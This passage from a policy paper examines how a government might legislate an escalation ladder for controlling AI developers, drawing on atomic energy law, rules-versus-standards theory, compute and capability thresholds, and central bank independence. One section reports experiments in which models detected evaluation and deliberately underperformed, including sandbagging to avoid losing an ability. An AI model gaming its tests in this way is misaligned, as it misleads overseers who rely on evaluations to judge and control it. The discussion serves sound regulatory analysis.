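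McMahon, who had led the fight for civilian control and now chaired the Joint Committee, lobbied hard for the bomb, as did the Pentagon. Truman asked three senior officials to study the question. On January 31, 1950, he met them for about seven minutes and told the commission to go ahead.

Truman's decision was legal. Under Section 6 the commission could make weapons only with the president's "express consent and direction", and his advisers could only advise him. Congress had placed no safeguard on this decision, so the crisis did not override one. Truman did not have to publish a reason, meet a test or wait for a vote. Anyone who hopes that a board of scientists will restrain a president under an AI ladder would need to give the board a vote, or at least require the president to answer its objections in public.

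Giving unwelcome advice also proved risky. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing where the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. If a future government asks experts to judge whether an AI trigger has been met, they will probably know about his case.

Civilian custody of the bombs, which Groves had opposed in 1946, also largely ended without a new law. Section 6 let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces whenever he thought it necessary for national defence. Truman mostly chose not to, and the commission kept almost the entire stockpile. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the armed forces came to hold nearly all of it, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In terms of the earlier model, Section 6 contained an escape clause that the president could use without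 penalty, so civilian custody lasted as a restraint only as long as he agreed with it.

Congress also adjusted the commission quickly. US Code (2009) lists five amendments by 1953 to the section that set it up. Some were trivial, but in 1948 a Republican Congress, expecting its party to win the White House that November, extended the first commissioners' terms only to 1950 instead of confirming them for the longer, staggered terms Truman wanted.

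### How the field opened

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries. American companies wanted to build reactors, and politicians worried about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. In 1954, eight years after closing the field to private companies, Congress replaced the 1946 Act with a new one.

| | Act of 1946 | Act of 1954 | After 1964 |
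|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | State ownership | Private ownership under licence | Private ownership under licence |
| Reactor fuel | State ownership | State ownership; companies leased it | Private ownership allowed |
| Weapons | State ownership | State ownership | State ownership |
| Restricted data | Release only if it did no harm to defence | Release if there was no "undue risk" | The same |

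Private investors still hesitated. No insurer would cover a large reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress capped what a reactor's owner would have to pay and promised $500 million of public money towards the damage. In 1974, ten years after the private ownership law, President Ford signed an act that abolished the commission and divided its work between two new agencies (US Department of Energy, 2025). Critics had long complained that the same body both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety.

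Congress made all these changes by ordinary legislation, as the drafters of the 1946 Act had expected. It is more surprising that the changes loosened state control. Reactors and fuel passed into private ownership within two decades, which may give some comfort to people who fear that state control never recedes. But the state gave up only what companies wanted and the armed forces could spare. It kept the weapons, and eighty years later restricted data is still secret from the moment it is created.

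### The ladder inside the 1954 Act

For a legislator who wants an escalation ladder for AI, the 1954 Act is a better model than the 1946 Act. Congress let private companies own reactors and told them before they invested what the state might do to them. US Congress' *Public Law 703* (1954) provides for time-limited licences, hearings, judicial review and revocation. If officials revoke a plant's licence but the public still needs its electricity, they can take possession of the plant and run it, paying the owner for its use.

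Only Congress can trigger a stronger power. Once it has declared a war or a national emergency, the regulator may suspend licences, take back nuclear material and order the operation of private reactors, again with compensation. Neither the regulator, which would gain the power, nor the president can make that declaration, a restriction similar to the Roman rule that a consul could not appoint himself dictator.

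In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than 100,000 people fled. The government did not take over the plant or the company, although regulators had statutory powers of takeover. They sent staff to the site and afterwards ordered the undamaged reactor next door to stay shut, which it did until 1985. This is weak evidence against the fear that writing takeover powers into law invites officials to use them, because it is only one accident and the operator was cooperating and had no reason to resist.

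### How close is the comparison with AI?

Aschenbrenner predicted a government AI project and asked readers to imagine a country that had let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. Ackerman and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission have made similar comparisons. Cheng and Katzke reject the comparison. In 2024 they described an AI industry with more than $1 trillion of private funding, tens of thousands of participants and effects across the whole economy. They thought that industry was unlike nuclear research or any industry a government had nationalized before.

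Both sides argue mostly about 1942, when the government began a crash programme. An escalation ladder raises the question Congress faced in 1946 and 1954: how to control a technology that already exists.

Atomic energy closely resembles AI in one respect, which is that its peaceful and military uses are hard to separate. Senator Johnson said in January 1946 that no scientist had told his committee the two could be kept apart. A power reactor makes bomb material, much as a model that can repair software can also attack it. In both cases, a law that covered only weapons would miss most of the danger.

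The comparison is weakest on ownership. In 1946 the government already owned the plants, paid the staff and controlled nearly all the knowledge, so the Act mainly changed which officials were in charge. The number of participants matters less than Cheng and Katzke suggest, because the Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. It matters more that the government was paying them. To reach the same position with AI, Congress would have to buy or take companies whose shareholders invested when no such law existed. The compensation could exceed any the government has paid for property before, though the government could avoid most of that cost by using forms of control short of ownership.

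Enriched uranium is also easier to control than an AI model. It comes from enormous plants, and officials can weigh it to check whether any is missing. A thief can copy a model's weights without removing the originals. Advanced chips are more like uranium, since few factories can make them and running large numbers of them takes a great deal of electricity. But private companies own most of these chips and also use them for harmless work. A state that took custody of the chips would have some control over future training runs but none over a model that had already leaked.

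Congress also had time in the 1940s. It spent ten months on the Act while the army guarded the country's only atomic plants. The first full-scale American nuclear power station did not start up until the end of 1957, so the mistake in Section 7 did little damage before Congress corrected it. But an error in an AI trigger could matter within weeks, because developers release new models several times a year. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when the Commerce Department sent its letter.

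In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and secrecy looked like a way to preserve that monopoly, which lasted three more years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project before Congress drafted the Act, and Britain, a former partner, became the third nuclear power partly because the Act shut it out. By contrast, several American companies and a number of Chinese ones already build advanced AI models. The June letter to Anthropic treated allies and rivals alike, as the Act had. If such orders became common, allied governments would have the same reason to build their own models that Britain had to build its own bomb.

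### Private research that came too close

The nuclear laws were eventually applied to companies somewhat like AI developers. In the 1960s the commission gave four companies permits to do their own research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. Centrifuges threatened to make bomb material much easier to produce. In the middle or late 1960s the commission asked the companies to stop, and all four did. But they had no centrifuge products on sale and no customers relying on the work, and they needed the commission's goodwill for their other nuclear work. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of what a company with hundreds of millions of users would do.

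For other new enrichment methods, officials replaced secrecy from birth with a threshold. Researchers may work in the open until a method shows a "reasonable potential for the separation of practical quantities" of bomb-usable material, the point that *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* jokingly calls "adolescence". The restrictions then apply. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified privately generated information about a laser enrichment method. Under the department's rules, the Secretary or the deputy must make any decision to classify private information personally and in writing.

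That is a capability trigger with a named official and a written record, and the government has used it on private research without taking over the company. It depends on judgement, since the rule does not define a "practical quantity", and the government has applied it to only a few firms. But it covers a method before anyone builds a plant. Congress can no longer legislate control of today's AI companies in advance, as it did for atomic energy in 1946, because customers already depend on them. It could still do so for capabilities that no model has yet shown, if it acted before a developer had customers who depended on those capabilities.

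## How precisely should the triggers for state control be written?

The enrichment rule leaves "practical quantities" undefined, so a company learns the limit only when the Secretary of Energy decides that its research has exceeded it. The drafters could have set a precise rule in advance by naming an amount in kilograms. "Practical quantities" is instead a standard, like "unacceptable risk", because somebody judges its meaning afterwards. The choice between a rule and a standard matters for an escalation ladder because officials have usually escaped earlier limits by interpreting a vague word conveniently.

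### What precision costs

Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) compares three ways of deciding when an airline pilot must stop flying. The regulator could ground everyone at 60, ground anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish long tables that combine factors such as age, experience, blood pressure and eyesight. Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous younger ones in the air. The unreasonable-risk standard matches the regulator's purpose, but people will interpret it differently. The tables might be both objective and accurate, but they would be tedious to apply. Adding exceptions to the age limit doesn't remove the problem, because an exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 is vague again, and one for pilots who can lift 150 pounds is clear but has little to do with flying.

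Triggers for AI involve the same trade-offs. A limit on the computing power used in training is like the birthday rule, "unacceptable risk" is like the vague phrase, and a long series of capability tests is like the tables.

Diver, loosely following Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), listed the drawbacks that a drafter should weigh. A precise rule usually takes more work to write, because drafters need information about its effects and have to settle disagreements that a vague phrase would hide. It is easier to obey and enforce, because people can predict how it applies. It will misclassify some cases that the drafters did not foresee, although officials also misclassify cases under a vague standard. Diver expected large bodies with divided members to prefer vague wording, since it leaves them less to agree on. Congress is such a body, so a takeover clause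 might end up as a vague standard because its members could not agree on a number.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes precise rules from vaguer standards by when their content is decided. Legislators can work out the content of a rule before people act, or write a standard and leave judges and officials to work it out afterwards, while people who want to obey have to guess. Which is better depends heavily on how often the law applies. Suppose a precise trigger costs 20 to draft and 1 each time it is applied, while a standard costs 2 to draft and 7 each time. The totals are equal after three applications. For mandatory testing, the precise trigger would become cheaper within months, because developers release several models a year. For a takeover that happens once, the precise trigger would cost 21 and the standard only 9.

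Kaplow also separated timing from complexity. The birthday limit misclassifies many pilots because it is simple, and drafters who know enough can write a more complicated rule. For AI, drafters often don't know enough. Even a very detailed rule written by Congress in 2026 couldn't describe a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why cost and credibility pull apart

Kaplow's reasoning seems to favour a standard for the top rungs:

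1. A precise trigger costs more to draft than a standard and less to apply.
2. The saving from precision therefore grows with the number of applications.
3. The state would take over a frontier developer very rarely, perhaps never.
4. So Congress should write the takeover trigger as a standard.

The need for credibility leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. A promise of restraint is credible only if the government would pay for breaking it.
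2. Nobody can make the government pay without being able to tell that it broke the promise.
3. Under a standard, outsiders often cannot tell, because the official settles its meaning in the act of deciding.
4. So Congress should write the takeover trigger as a precise rule.

The argument from cost is weakest in its claim that the clause would rarely be applied. Kaplow's costs include what people spend on working out how the law applies to them, and developers would consult a takeover clause much more often than officials would use it. If five companies each checked it before four large training runs a year, the clause would be applied twenty times a year without a single takeover. By the invented figures above, the precise rule would then be far cheaper. Only a few of those runs would come close enough to the line to need much study, so the correct count lies between one and twenty.

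The rarity of takeovers also makes it harder to predict how a standard will be applied. Diver noted that if everyone in aviation already understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the phrase would be as clear as the number. Vague phrases acquire shared meanings through use, as "reasonable care" has over thousands of lawsuits. Courts will never decide enough takeover cases to give "unacceptable risk" a shared meaning.

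A better argument for a standard is that mistakes on the top rungs are so serious. Diver concluded that policymakers should use flexible or intricate formulas where misclassification does great harm. Wrongfully seizing a company would do such harm, and so would failing to stop a catastrophe.

A trigger can also be precise without being checkable. The June 2026 order used classified benchmarks, which may be precise, but a developer cannot compare its model with a number it is not allowed to see.

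### What the existing thresholds measure

Legislators and companies have already written five kinds of triggers. So far, these lead only to duties such as testing and reporting, or to a company's own safeguards, not to a state takeover.

| Trigger | What it measures | Example | How it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Effort put into a model | 10²⁵ operations in the EU; 10²⁶ in three US states | Within a few years, as training becomes more efficient |
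| Capability tests | Performance under test conditions | Thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks | Sometimes within months, once models pass the tests |
| Incidents | Harm that has already happened | "Critical safety incidents" in state law | Slowly, but the signal comes late |
| Automation of AI research | How much models speed up the making of models | OpenAI's framework of 2025 | Each year the baseline becomes harder to reconstruct |
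| Official judgment | Whatever the official considers relevant | The European Commission's power to designate models | Hardly at all, but nobody can predict it |

**Compute.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the developer can show otherwise (European Commission, *Article 51*). California's 2025 law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶. New York and Illinois use the same figure as California, and their laws take effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois was the third state to adopt the same core template.

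Engineers can estimate compute before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 30 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European line and just below the American one. The difference between the two lines shows that neither marks a natural boundary between safe and dangerous models.

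Compute is a flawed trigger because it measures effort rather than danger. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer can reproduce a model trained with 10²⁶ operations three years later with an eighth of the compute. Meanwhile, as budgets grow, ordinary models cross the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, predicted both problems. A 2025 comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons suggested that both were already happening in Europe, since many models had probably passed the threshold there and the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier abilities with less compute. The American laws count compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the compute a model uses while answering, which can also make it more capable. A developer might also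 arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

Regulators are unsure where to draw such lines. The European Commission uses a separate, lower compute threshold to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and it raised this from 10²² to 10²³ between a working paper and its final guidelines of July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). New York stopped using compute to decide which developers count as "large" and now uses revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. Revenue is easy to check and indicates which companies can afford the paperwork, but it doesn't indicate which models are dangerous.

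Capability tests, which measure what a model can do, track the danger more closely, but none of the three states wrote a test score into law. California requires large developers to set their own thresholds for catastrophic capabilities in a published framework and to comply with it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, published frameworks are becoming the common core of frontier AI law.

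A developer can change its own threshold if the threshold becomes inconvenient. The California law requires it to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but not to get anyone's permission. Anthropic could still have replaced its pause commitment in February 2026 if it had explained why. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit, the first such requirement in the country according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But the auditors check whether the developer followed its framework and the other requirements, not whether the threshold was in the right place.

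Most company thresholds are also judgment-based standards rather than test scores. OpenAI's April 2025 framework reserved its "High" biological category for models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Evaluators can run many tests and still disagree about whether the help is "meaningful". Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI was preparing a new framework that August, so a statute that had copied either company's 2025 wording would already be out of date.

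The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same list of "critical safety incidents" as the California law. The list includes harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A "catastrophic risk" is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

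An incident is the hardest trigger to dispute because people can usually see that it has happened, but it comes after some of the damage is done. On the sample ladder, the trigger for taking custody of a developer's weights is theft or near-theft by a foreign state. Under the state laws, stealing weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and study it for a year without creating a duty to report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gap.

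Developers worry about models that can do AI research, because each generation might then build the next one faster than people could supervise. OpenAI's 2025 framework set its highest threshold at the point where a leap between model generations takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, on a sustained basis. The threshold in Anthropic's old policy was a model's ability to fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. None of the three state laws has a comparable threshold, although California and New York require large developers to submit regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

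This trigger measures the most important change for anyone worried about losing control of AI, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Only the company knows how its staff spend their days, and nobody can observe how fast the same staff would have worked without the models. Even Anthropic found in February 2026 it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold.

**Official judgment.** The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even when its compute is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It must consider a list of criteria that includes the quality of the training data and the number of users. Diver doubted that such lists make a standard much clearer when nobody states how much each item counts. The Commission can amend the list, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, so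 it has a good deal of control over the grounds for its own decisions.

### Fourteen alarms, five dangerous models

Capability tests seem the natural basis for a takeover trigger because they come closest to the danger while still giving some warning. Even a good test produces errors, and how many are acceptable can depend on which step of the escalation it triggers.

Suppose regulators test 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, this produces 4.5 correct alarms (90% of 5) and 9.5 false ones (10% of 95). Only about 32% of the alarms are correct, even though most people would call the test accurate. If only one of the 100 models were dangerous, the share would fall to about 8%.

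At the testing stage, an alarm leads to a closer examination. The developers of nine or ten safe models lose a few weeks, and the regulators find most of the dangerous ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off. If the same alarm led to a takeover, the state would take control of about two safe models for every dangerous one, and returning the companies later would not undo the damage.

Somebody who expects a dangerous model to kill millions might accept that ratio. On the figures above, a takeover after a single alarm is worthwhile if preventing one disaster is worth more than about 2.1 wrongful takeovers. But this compares a takeover with doing nothing, and the state could instead order a halt and test again. If a second test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, 4.05 dangerous models and 0.95 safe ones fail both. About 81% of takeovers would then be justified.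 The number of dangerous models that avoid takeover would rise from 0.5 to 0.95, so the state would need to keep lighter measures in place for models that fail only one test.

Regulators could also use different pass marks for different rungs. With a stricter definition of failure, the test might catch only 60% of the dangerous models but flag just 1% of the safe ones, producing 3 correct alarms and 0.95 false ones. Because it would miss two dangerous models, it would be a poor trigger for further testing, where a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary examination, but a much better trigger for a takeover.

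False alarms could also give developers of safe models a reason to avoid testing if a single alarm were enough to trigger the takeover rung. A safe model has a 10% chance of failing the original test and a 19% chance of failing at least one of two unrelated tests. In the earlier reporting game, a developer concealed its results once the risk of a takeover exceeded one in nine, or about 11%.

### Can tests bear that much weight?

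These figures depend on a dangerous model behaving the same way whether or not it is being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites research in which recent models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Rost adds that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve the problem. A government can usually order a company to disclose a trade secret, but disclosure helps less if the company doesn't know what its model can do either.

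Earlier experiments suggest that a model that knows about a threshold could underperform to stay below it. In December 2024 the testing organization Apollo Research gave models a set of multiplication problems and told them in an accompanying document that a score above 50% would lead to the removal of their mathematical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. In the same year Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that people could instruct models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while still doing well on ordinary ones. Both experiments used artificial settings and models that are now old, so they show that underperformance is possible but not how common it is. Still, a published trigger for state control would give a model the same kind of information as Apollo's document.

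If recognition of this sort cut the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 90% to 50%, the hundred models would produce 2.5 correct alarms and still 9.5 false ones. A second test would help less than it did above, because a model that hides an ability from one test will probably hide it from a similar one.

Evaluators have some ways to uncover hidden abilities. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the user typed a password, and found that a little more training on good examples often brought the ability out. Those models were not trying to resist the extra training, and a more capable one might. Still, a government that wants to rely on tests should give its evaluators the power to retrain a copy of the model as well as question it.

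Test results can differ from real use even when a model hides nothing. After release, customers connect the model to other software, train it further and look for ways around its safeguards, as somebody did with Fable 5. Tests can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that passes a quick test of biological knowledge, as Anthropic's did, may still not help somebody build a weapon in a laboratory.

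High and low scores therefore deserve different treatment. A model can deliberately score below its ability but can't easily score above it, so a high score is good evidence of an ability, if not of actual harm. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety. This makes test-based triggers more likely to produce forbearance than the example suggests, especially for the models that matter most.

A drafter might respond by relying on what models do outside tests. The state laws partly do this by not counting a model's deception of its developer as an incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. That exception sensibly avoids penalizing companies for careful testing, but it also means the government may never learn of the earliest sign that a model is deceptive.

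### Mixing rules and standards

No single kind of trigger works well on every rung, so most practical designs combine different kinds. Each combination restores some of the discretion that the ladder was meant to remove.

The simplest combination puts precise rules on the low rungs and standards on the high ones. This fits Kaplow's point about frequency and Diver's observation that transparent rules suit offences that are easy to conceal, such as failing to report a test result. Approval before release resembles a licence, which Diver expected to depend on vaguer criteria because an official has to predict how something complicated will turn out. The objection is that this design gives officials the most discretion where developers have most to lose, so a company that trusted the reporting rung completely might still conceal its results.

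Another option is a presumption that the developer can rebut, as in the EU. A developer above the compute threshold can escape the additional duties by showing that its model does not present systemic risks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. The threshold is an easy first filter, and the developer, which has the most information, has a reason to disclose it. But the Commission decides whether the argument succeeds, so it could be lenient with a European company and strict with an American one while applying the same text.

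The burden of proof could also shift as the government's measures become more severe. For milder measures, such as testing, it makes sense to place the burden on the developer, who knows the model best and loses little from an unnecessary test. Before taking custody of the weights or control of management, the government should have to prove the danger, because a mistake might be irreversible. This requirement would restrain officials only if someone outside the government could examine the evidence, including the classified part.

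Thresholds also need updating, and existing laws differ on who can do it. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models as technology changes. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The law directs it to consider three criteria that are good for any trigger: how early a developer can know that the law will cover its model, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

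Europe's method is faster, and California's gives developers more assurance. A fast method could let officials lower a threshold to reach a particular company, or raise it to spare one. Congress could reduce that risk by applying each change only to models whose training begins afterwards, and by limiting how far the threshold may move in a year. Neither limit would help with an existing model that turned out to be more dangerous than expected, so the thirty-day emergency halt discussed earlier would have to cover that case.

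For the takeover rungs, the most promising trigger combines a fact that outsiders can check with a judgment that an official must defend. Congress might let the government take control of a developer's management only if the developer had disobeyed a halt order that a court had upheld and a named official had found in writing that no lighter measure would protect the public. The written finding would prevent a trivial act of disobedience from automatically causing a takeover. Requiring disobedience would also give developers a firmer assurance than a promise about test scores, because a company that obeyed could be confident of keeping its management whatever its models turned out to be capable of.

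A reluctant official could still decline to make the finding, so the clause would also need a deadline for a decision, like the one suggested earlier for halt orders. The combination also would not cover a company that obeys every order but cannot keep a foreign intelligence service out of its servers. The state might then need custody of the weights even though the developer had done nothing wrong. In that case the trigger would have to depend on an assessment of the company's security, and outsiders could not fully check that assessment without learning where the security was weak.

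## Would an independent authority keep the promise better than elected officials?

An official would have to judge, from evidence that outsiders cannot see, whether a developer's security was bad enough to justify state custody of its weights. If that official answers to the president, developers have to trust the president. Congress could instead delegate the decision to people whom the president cannot easily direct or dismiss. Governments have long used delegation to bind themselves to their commitments, above all in monetary policy.

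### Appointing someone stricter

Delegation helps only if the official's goals differ slightly from the government's. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Such a banker has less reason to surprise people with inflation, so people expect less of it. But when a large supply shock hits, such as a jump in the oil price, the banker does too little to protect jobs. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore gives inflation a "large, but finite" weight.

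The earlier model of the ladder produces a similar trade-off. Suppose an official shares the government's bias, b, but also dislikes departing from r, the rung that the triggers indicate. The official picks the rung x that minimizes

(x − θ − b)² + w(x − r)²

where θ is the best rung for society and w is the weight the official puts on keeping to the ladder. With a bias of one rung towards overreach, and triggers that track 80% of the variation in θ, the results are these:

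| Weight on the ladder, w | Average loss to society | Rungs added when the true need is four above the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the government's own view) | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| 1.25 | 0.44 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited (a rigid ladder) | 0.80 | 0 |

An official with a weight of 1.25 does better than any of the ceilings and escape clauses in the earlier examples, and the average loss would be the same if the government leaned towards forbearance. But in a crisis that calls for four extra rungs, this official adds only 2.2.

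These figures assume that the government can't replace the official afterwards. If a president could appoint somebody with a weight of zero the day before a seizure, the loss would return to 1. The economist Bennett McCallum made this objection to central bank independence in 1995. He argued that delegation only relocates the problem, because a government that would break its promise about inflation can also break its promise to leave the central bank alone.

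### What central banks show

Central banks offer the most evidence on whether delegation works. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen developed countries and found higher and more variable inflation where politicians controlled the central bank. They found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. On that evidence, independence reduced inflation with almost no economic drawback, a better result than Rogoff's theory would predict.

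Critics doubt that central bank independence itself lowers inflation. Countries that already wanted stable prices may have been more likely to set up independent banks. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argues that the financial sector was the most prominent group opposing inflation, and that both independence and inflation varied with how effective its opposition was. A government that declares its central bank independent without support from such a group may not reduce inflation for long.

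The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* (2007) adds that researchers had to turn legal clauses into scores, and that they mixed years of fixed and floating exchange rates. It also points out that insulating the bank's governing board from politics had a negligible effect on inflation, a result the original researchers tended to neglect. Not having to finance the government's deficits seemed to matter most, and a clear mandate for stable prices was also associated with low inflation.

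If that result carries over to AI, a takeover authority's job security matters less than the temptations it faces. The body that decides whether a trigger has been met should not run the seized company, hire its engineers or draw its budget from the proceeds, and it also needs a narrow goal.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found, roughly, that central bank independence lowers inflation in countries with middling checks on politicians. Where checks are strong, policy is already tolerable, so reform has little to fix. Where they are weak, rulers ignore the reform, as Zimbabwe's government did after giving its central bank more autonomy in 1995. The evidence is only suggestive, because governments often adopted independence alongside other measures against inflation, and the difference between countries with middling and weak checks was not statistically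 clear. The United States has strong checks on the president in general but much weaker ones in national security, so for AI it may resemble a country with weaker checks.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe a "seesaw effect". After Colombia and Argentina made their central banks independent in the early 1990s, inflation fell but government spending rose, perhaps because politicians who could no longer print money looked for another way to reward supporters. A president who lost control over halt orders might similarly use procurement bans more.

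Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, offer an answer to McCallum. Delegation is more likely to make a promise credible where several political actors have a veto, and politicians in such countries are also less likely to replace the central bank's governor. Their earlier paper, *When does delegation improve credibility?* (1998), explained that checks and balances keep any single actor from overriding the bank. They expected the largest gains in credibility where the parties are far apart, presumably because one party then blocks what another wants to do to the bank.

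By that test, an American statute creating an AI authority would be fairly secure, since many actors can block a repeal. But its officials might not be, because if the president can dismiss them without anyone else's consent, he or she could undermine the authority's independence without repealing the statute.

Regulators also differ from central banks in more than their subject matter. Gilardi (2007) compared the formal independence of the two across Western Europe and found a pattern that casts doubt on the usual explanations, including the idea that governments delegate to make their promises credible.

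### What Congress would hand over

An AI authority could make up to three decisions: whether events have met a trigger, which rung the trigger calls for, and whether to order control. A government could assign these decisions to different people.

Of the three decisions, independent experts are best suited to judging whether a trigger has been met. This is mostly a question of fact, it comes up often enough for them to build a record, and they can give reasons that other experts can criticize. Choosing the rung is partly a political decision, because it requires weighing the danger against the harm to customers, the armed forces and competition with China. Ordering control means using force against a private company if it resists, and few democracies would leave that to people whom no elected official can overrule. It might be sensible to have the experts judge whether the trigger has been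 met, fix the permitted rungs in the statute, and leave the order to the president or a department head.

Even the experts' part requires protected terms and funding, not just a law that calls the experts independent. Members need staggered terms longer than a president's, like the fourteen-year terms of Federal Reserve governors, so that no president appoints all of them at once. The authority also needs money that neither Congress nor the White House can cut off during a dispute. The Federal Reserve funds itself, and a levy on large training runs could fund an AI authority, but an authority that depended on fees from five companies would have a reason to keep all five in business.

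Staff and access are harder to secure. Frontier developers pay researchers far more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows, so Congress would have to exempt the authority from it. Evaluators would also need standing access to models, including the right to retrain copies to look for hidden abilities, because if they had to ask each time, they would see only what the developer or the NSA chose to show them.

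### Who can dismiss the officials

The Constitution does not mention dismissal except by impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, from dismissal without cause. The justices reasoned that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive. Congress gave members of many later boards similar protection.

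In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court refused to extend this protection to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency with a single director. It struck down the director's protection but left the bureau and its powers in place.

On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commission exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, and that the president must be able to dismiss at will anyone who exercises that power. An AI authority that ordered a developer to stop training would be exercising the same kind of power. The old Atomic Energy Commission's protection against dismissal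 would probably fail today too.

The same day, the Supreme Court kept one exception by five votes to four. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), it refused to let Trump immediately remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor he had accused of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The majority held that Congress may protect the governors from dismissal without cause, and that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before being removed. Roberts traced the protection back to the Revolutionary War, when Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. To restore trust, he wrote, Congress had "to tie its own hands" by giving the power to print money to a bank it did not control.

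That is nearly identical to the economists' case for delegation, and it fits AI reasonably well. But the legal exception rests on history. The First Congress chartered a national bank outside the president's control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as that bank's descendant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), courts may look for similar founding-era models when other officials claim protection from removal. AI has no obvious model of this kind. The early republic's closest equivalent to a dangerous strategic technology was probably its arsenals, which answered to the Secretary of War.

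Congress also could not easily use the exception by putting the Federal Reserve in charge of the ladder. In a footnote, the majority declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". An exception for AI would also need votes from justices who supported the *Slaughter* ruling. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities, and Kavanaugh stressed the danger of unsettling an institution on which the world economy depends, a concern that would not apply to a new AI authority.

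Even the surviving protection is under strain. The Court noted that Trump could try again to fire Cook if he followed proper procedure, and the White House has since set up a "committee of inquiry" to recommend whether there is cause. Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other Trump appointees, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook's lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives December 14 as the date of the hearing. If the courts accept the committee's process, "for cause" protection may do little more than delay a firing by a few months.

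### Designs that might survive

*Slaughter* leaves some room for a body that only finds facts. Roberts distinguished executive power from investigative and informative work, which can merely assist Congress. Testing models and publishing the results would probably count as the latter, but a panel's findings alone could have little effect.

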